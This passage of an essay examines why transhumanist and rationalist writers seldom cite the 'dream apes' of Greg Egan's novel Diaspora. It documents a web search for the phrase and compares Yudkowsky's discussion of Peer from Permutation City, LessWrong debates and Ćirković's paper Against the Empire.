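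A commenter disagreed and defended a kind of lock-in, in which people keep their terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, and change only their instrumental values as they learn what serves those ends. Someone who cares about human happiness but thinks some race is subhuman can meet its members, discover the mistake and start caring about them without changing what they ultimately value. The author replied that people are often unclear about which of their values are terminal. That seems right, and it makes the commenter's rule hard to follow, but the rule still helps explain what is wrong with Inoshiro's outlook. The rule requires people to keep learning, while Inoshiro has locked in both the belief that striving is futile and a refusal to look at the evidence.

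The author adds in a footnote that the danger would be smaller if humanity were spreading to the stars and its branches changing in different directions, since at least some of them would keep whatever any given person would miss. Before the burst, the fleshers were in roughly that position. The dream apes had given up language, but the statics and the bridgers kept it, so humanity lost far less than it would have if everyone had made the founders' choice.

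## How often transhumanist and rationalist writers use the image

The dream apes would suit many of these arguments, because they are a ready-made case of people giving up intelligence on purpose. But a search on 6 December 2026 found no transhumanist or rationalist writer who mentions them, even in passing. (The rationalists are a loose online community that grew up around the forum LessWrong. They write mostly about how to reason well and about the dangers of advanced AI.)

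The search is decent evidence that transhumanist and rationalist writers rarely use the image, but it had large gaps and could easily have missed some uses.

### The search and its gaps

The search consisted of seven web queries, plus one query on the preprint server arXiv and one on Wikipedia. The web queries were:

- "dream apes" Egan Diaspora LessWrong
- "dream apes" Greg Egan
- "dream ape" Diaspora Egan value drift self-modification
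- LessWrong comment Egan Diaspora "dream apes" gave up language devolved humans
- Greg Egan Diaspora review exuberants "dream apes" bridgers fleshers novel review
- "dream apes" transhumanism primitivism give up intelligence Egan forum comment
- "dream apes" Egan "Diaspora" reddit slatestarcodex OR rational OR printSF

The search engine does not match exact phrases, so the quotation marks had little effect. Two of the queries named LessWrong, but neither searched the site's own archive of posts and comments. There were no separate searches of the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good, or of the blogs Overcoming Bias and Astral Codex Ten. A few pages from the EA Forum and Astral Codex Ten did come up, but the phrase was not in the excerpts shown in the search results, and nobody opened the pages to check the rest.

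The most serious gap is probably two old mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Transhumanists were already arguing on Extropians when *Diaspora* came out in 1997, and SL4 started a few years later. Someone who had just read the novel could easily have brought up the dream apes on either list.

The queries also missed two pages that discuss the dream apes, the TV Tropes entry and Rupert Cocke's essay, so they could have missed a remark deep in a comment thread too. A well-known essay about the dream apes would have been harder to miss, because other people would have quoted and linked to it.

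### Where the phrase does turn up

The queries found four texts besides the novel: Wikipedia's article, a blog that copied it in March 2010, the publisher's blurb on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book, and a three-star reader review on StoryGraph. The review, by clivemeister, mentions the dream apes in half a sentence as one of the forms that fleshers have taken. TV Tropes and Cocke bring the total to six.

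| Text | Date | Context | What the mention concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | By March 2010 | Article on the novel | Setting, with a primitivist motive |
| Blog copy of Wikipedia | March 2010 | Reprint | The same |
| Publisher's blurb | No date found | Booksellers' pages | Setting only |
| clivemeister | No date found | Reader's review | Setting only |
| TV Tropes | No date found | Catalogue of story devices | Plot, with a primitivist motive |
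| Cocke | No date found | Essay on present-day politics | Liana's speech, with a primitivist motive |

None of the six uses the dream apes to argue about value drift or self-modification. Wikipedia, TV Tropes and Cocke mention primitivism, the wish to return to a simpler, more natural life, but only as a guess at why the founders gave up their intelligence. Cocke comes closest to using the image in an argument, because he applies Egan's chapter to something outside the novel. But his title refers to the bridgers, and the dream apes appear because they are in the speech he reprints.

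### Whether these writers know Egan

Transhumanists and rationalists have read Egan, so unfamiliarity with his work doesn't explain why they rarely use the image. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, names the early Egan as his favourite science fiction author in *Complex Novelty* (2008). One LessWrong commenter credits Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* with introducing them to transhumanist ideas, and another had read all of Egan before finding the site.

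Egan has mocked his transhumanist and rationalist admirers in his fiction. His 2010 novel *Zendegi* includes an unflattering character who blogs at overpoweringfalsehood.com, a parody of Overcoming Bias, and a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" modelled on the institute where Yudkowsky worked. His story "Death and the Gorgon", in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's*, is much harsher. A charity called Optimized Giving runs a lottery in which terminally ill people can win free cryonic suspension, the freezing of their heads in the hope of later revival. The lottery turns out to be a way of paying them to commit murders.

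LessWrong readers have discussed the story at length. One reviewer enjoyed it but complained that it mostly dismisses the community's ideas without giving reasons against them. The reviewer was also puzzled that Egan scoffs at the danger from powerful AI, and pointed to *Diaspora*, where the polis citizens are peaceful but run at 800 times human speed and, the reviewer argued, could surely have destroyed the fleshers in a war. One commenter reported reading all of "Orphanogenesis", the novel's first chapter, to a chatbot to help it understand itself.

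At least some transhumanist and rationalist writers know *Diaspora* in detail and use it in arguments about AI. They refer to the polis citizens but don't mention the dream apes.

This may be related to their disagreements with Egan. LessWrong commenters have repeatedly attacked his suggestion that a patient human with a large notebook could understand any alien. One asked readers to imagine a patient ant in the human's place, with a very large surface on which to leave scent marks. Another accepted the suggestion for the sake of argument, but pointed out that AI could still be millions of times faster than humans, copy itself and coordinate far better. The second commenter's point seems logically right, since Egan's claim places no limit on speed.

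The dispute is about whether anything lies above the human level. The dream apes show only what it might be like to fall below it, and neither side doubts that this is possible.

### Peer and his table legs

Yudkowsky took his image of self-modification gone wrong from *Permutation City*. Peer, an uploaded man in that novel, has software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. When Yudkowsky's quotation begins, Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.

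Yudkowsky finds this "utterly horrifying". He thinks that much of the fun in life comes from learning, and that the last table leg taught Peer nothing new. He then considers the objection that clever people should run out of fun sooner because they learn faster, while chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human. His ironic solution is for Peer "to become stupid enough that carving table legs is difficult again".

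That is very nearly the dream apes' story, but Yudkowsky doesn't mention them, although his essay is about Egan and he admires Egan's early work. His example is an ordinary chimpanzee, which could never understand a Rubik's Cube. He argues that as a mind improves, some problems become too easy to be interesting, but others that were impossible become solvable. He concludes that humans can have far more kinds of fun than chimpanzees can.

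Applied to the dream apes, this suggests that the founders deprived their descendants of a great deal. But Yudkowsky is worried about very long-lived people running out of things to do. He argues that even if the amount of fun grew only with the square of a mind's size, there would be more than anyone could bear to use. Halving a mind's size would then leave a quarter of the fun. If dream apes live about as long as other apes, that might well be enough.

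Some commenters defended Peer. One called his life "totally acceptable" and possibly delightful, since carving satisfies him completely. Another, who had taken a username from him, argued that his method makes sense given his assumptions. Peer expects to live for ever and sees no value in repeating exactly the same experience, so choosing passions at random will eventually take him through every kind of fun he can have. A third commenter wasn't worried about running out of new experiences, and proposed deleting some memories so that old ones would feel new. This is a mild version of what the founders of the dream apes chose, but this commenter didn't mention the dream apes either.

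A rough count for Peer comes from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, where the copy of the essay lists twelve posts and four comments that link to it. Nine of the posts date from the five weeks after the essay appeared and belong to Yudkowsky's own series on fun, and another is a rerun of the essay. The other six links run from 2009 to 2021. This count isn't directly comparable with the zero for the dream apes, because it comes from an automatic list of links instead of a web search, and someone can link to the essay without caring about Peer. Still, a well-known essay discusses Peer, and apparently none discusses the dream apes.

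Other writers in this area have also found their examples elsewhere. Bostrom and Ord used lead paint and *Australopithecus*, and Sotala used viral RNA. Readers can follow these examples without knowing Egan's novel.

Academic critics of science fiction have also taken an interest in *Permutation City*, the novel in which Peer appears. Farnell's article on it, *Attempting Immortality* (2000), opens with a passage about where the line falls between radical self-transformation and death, a question Yatima also faces about Inoshiro.

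### What other readers take from *Diaspora*

The dream apes are also missing from two discussions of *Diaspora* where they would have fitted well. One took place in early 2018 on the forum of Orion's Arm, a science fiction setting that volunteers write together online. The thread, *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, describes the novel as an early influence on the project and quotes the transhumanist Anders Sandberg's praise for the book.

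A member called stevebowers says there that the novel's main attraction is its various types of intelligent being, and goes through Yatima, the statics, the exuberants and the gleisners. He considers inventing a society based on the gleisners. Rynn, who started the thread, prefers the bridgers and had already thought about a similar idea for Orion's Arm. Rynn points out that Egan uses the idea again late in the novel, when an uploaded flesher makes a chain of slightly different copies of himself to communicate with aliens. Bridgers and gleisners give a writer a lot to work with because they talk, travel and deal with strangers. It would be harder to build a story around the dream apes, who do little of this, and that may be why Egan gives them so little space.

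The other discussion is *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković. It argues that advanced civilisations will probably stay compact and use their resources better, like city-states, instead of spreading across the galaxy like empires. He criticises transhumanists for expecting minds without bodies to keep the ambitions of animals, but he knows their circle well and thanks Bostrom, Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson for discussions.

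Ćirković cites *Diaspora* twice. He first uses it to answer the claim that a civilisation which stays at home would lose interest in the universe and play computer games. He replies that some of Egan's polises do turn inward, but others study the physical world, and their curiosity proves vital to humanity's survival.

The second supports his claim about motives. Polis citizens have no genes to pass on and no genetic relatives to favour, so the usual biological reasons for expansion no longer apply to them. The example is a little awkward for him, because Egan's citizens do spread through the galaxy. It supports his view that biology would stop driving expansion more than it supports his prediction that expansion would stop.

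Between the two citations, Ćirković suggests what might replace biological drives. He quotes the historian of science Steven J. Dick, who proposed that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. Dick adds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

The dream apes' founders did the reverse, giving up intelligence although they had the technology to improve their minds. Ćirković could fairly answer that he is writing about civilisations that have left biology behind, which the dream apes never did. He could also say that one small exception, especially a fictional one, does not disprove a general tendency. But he does not discuss the dream apes.
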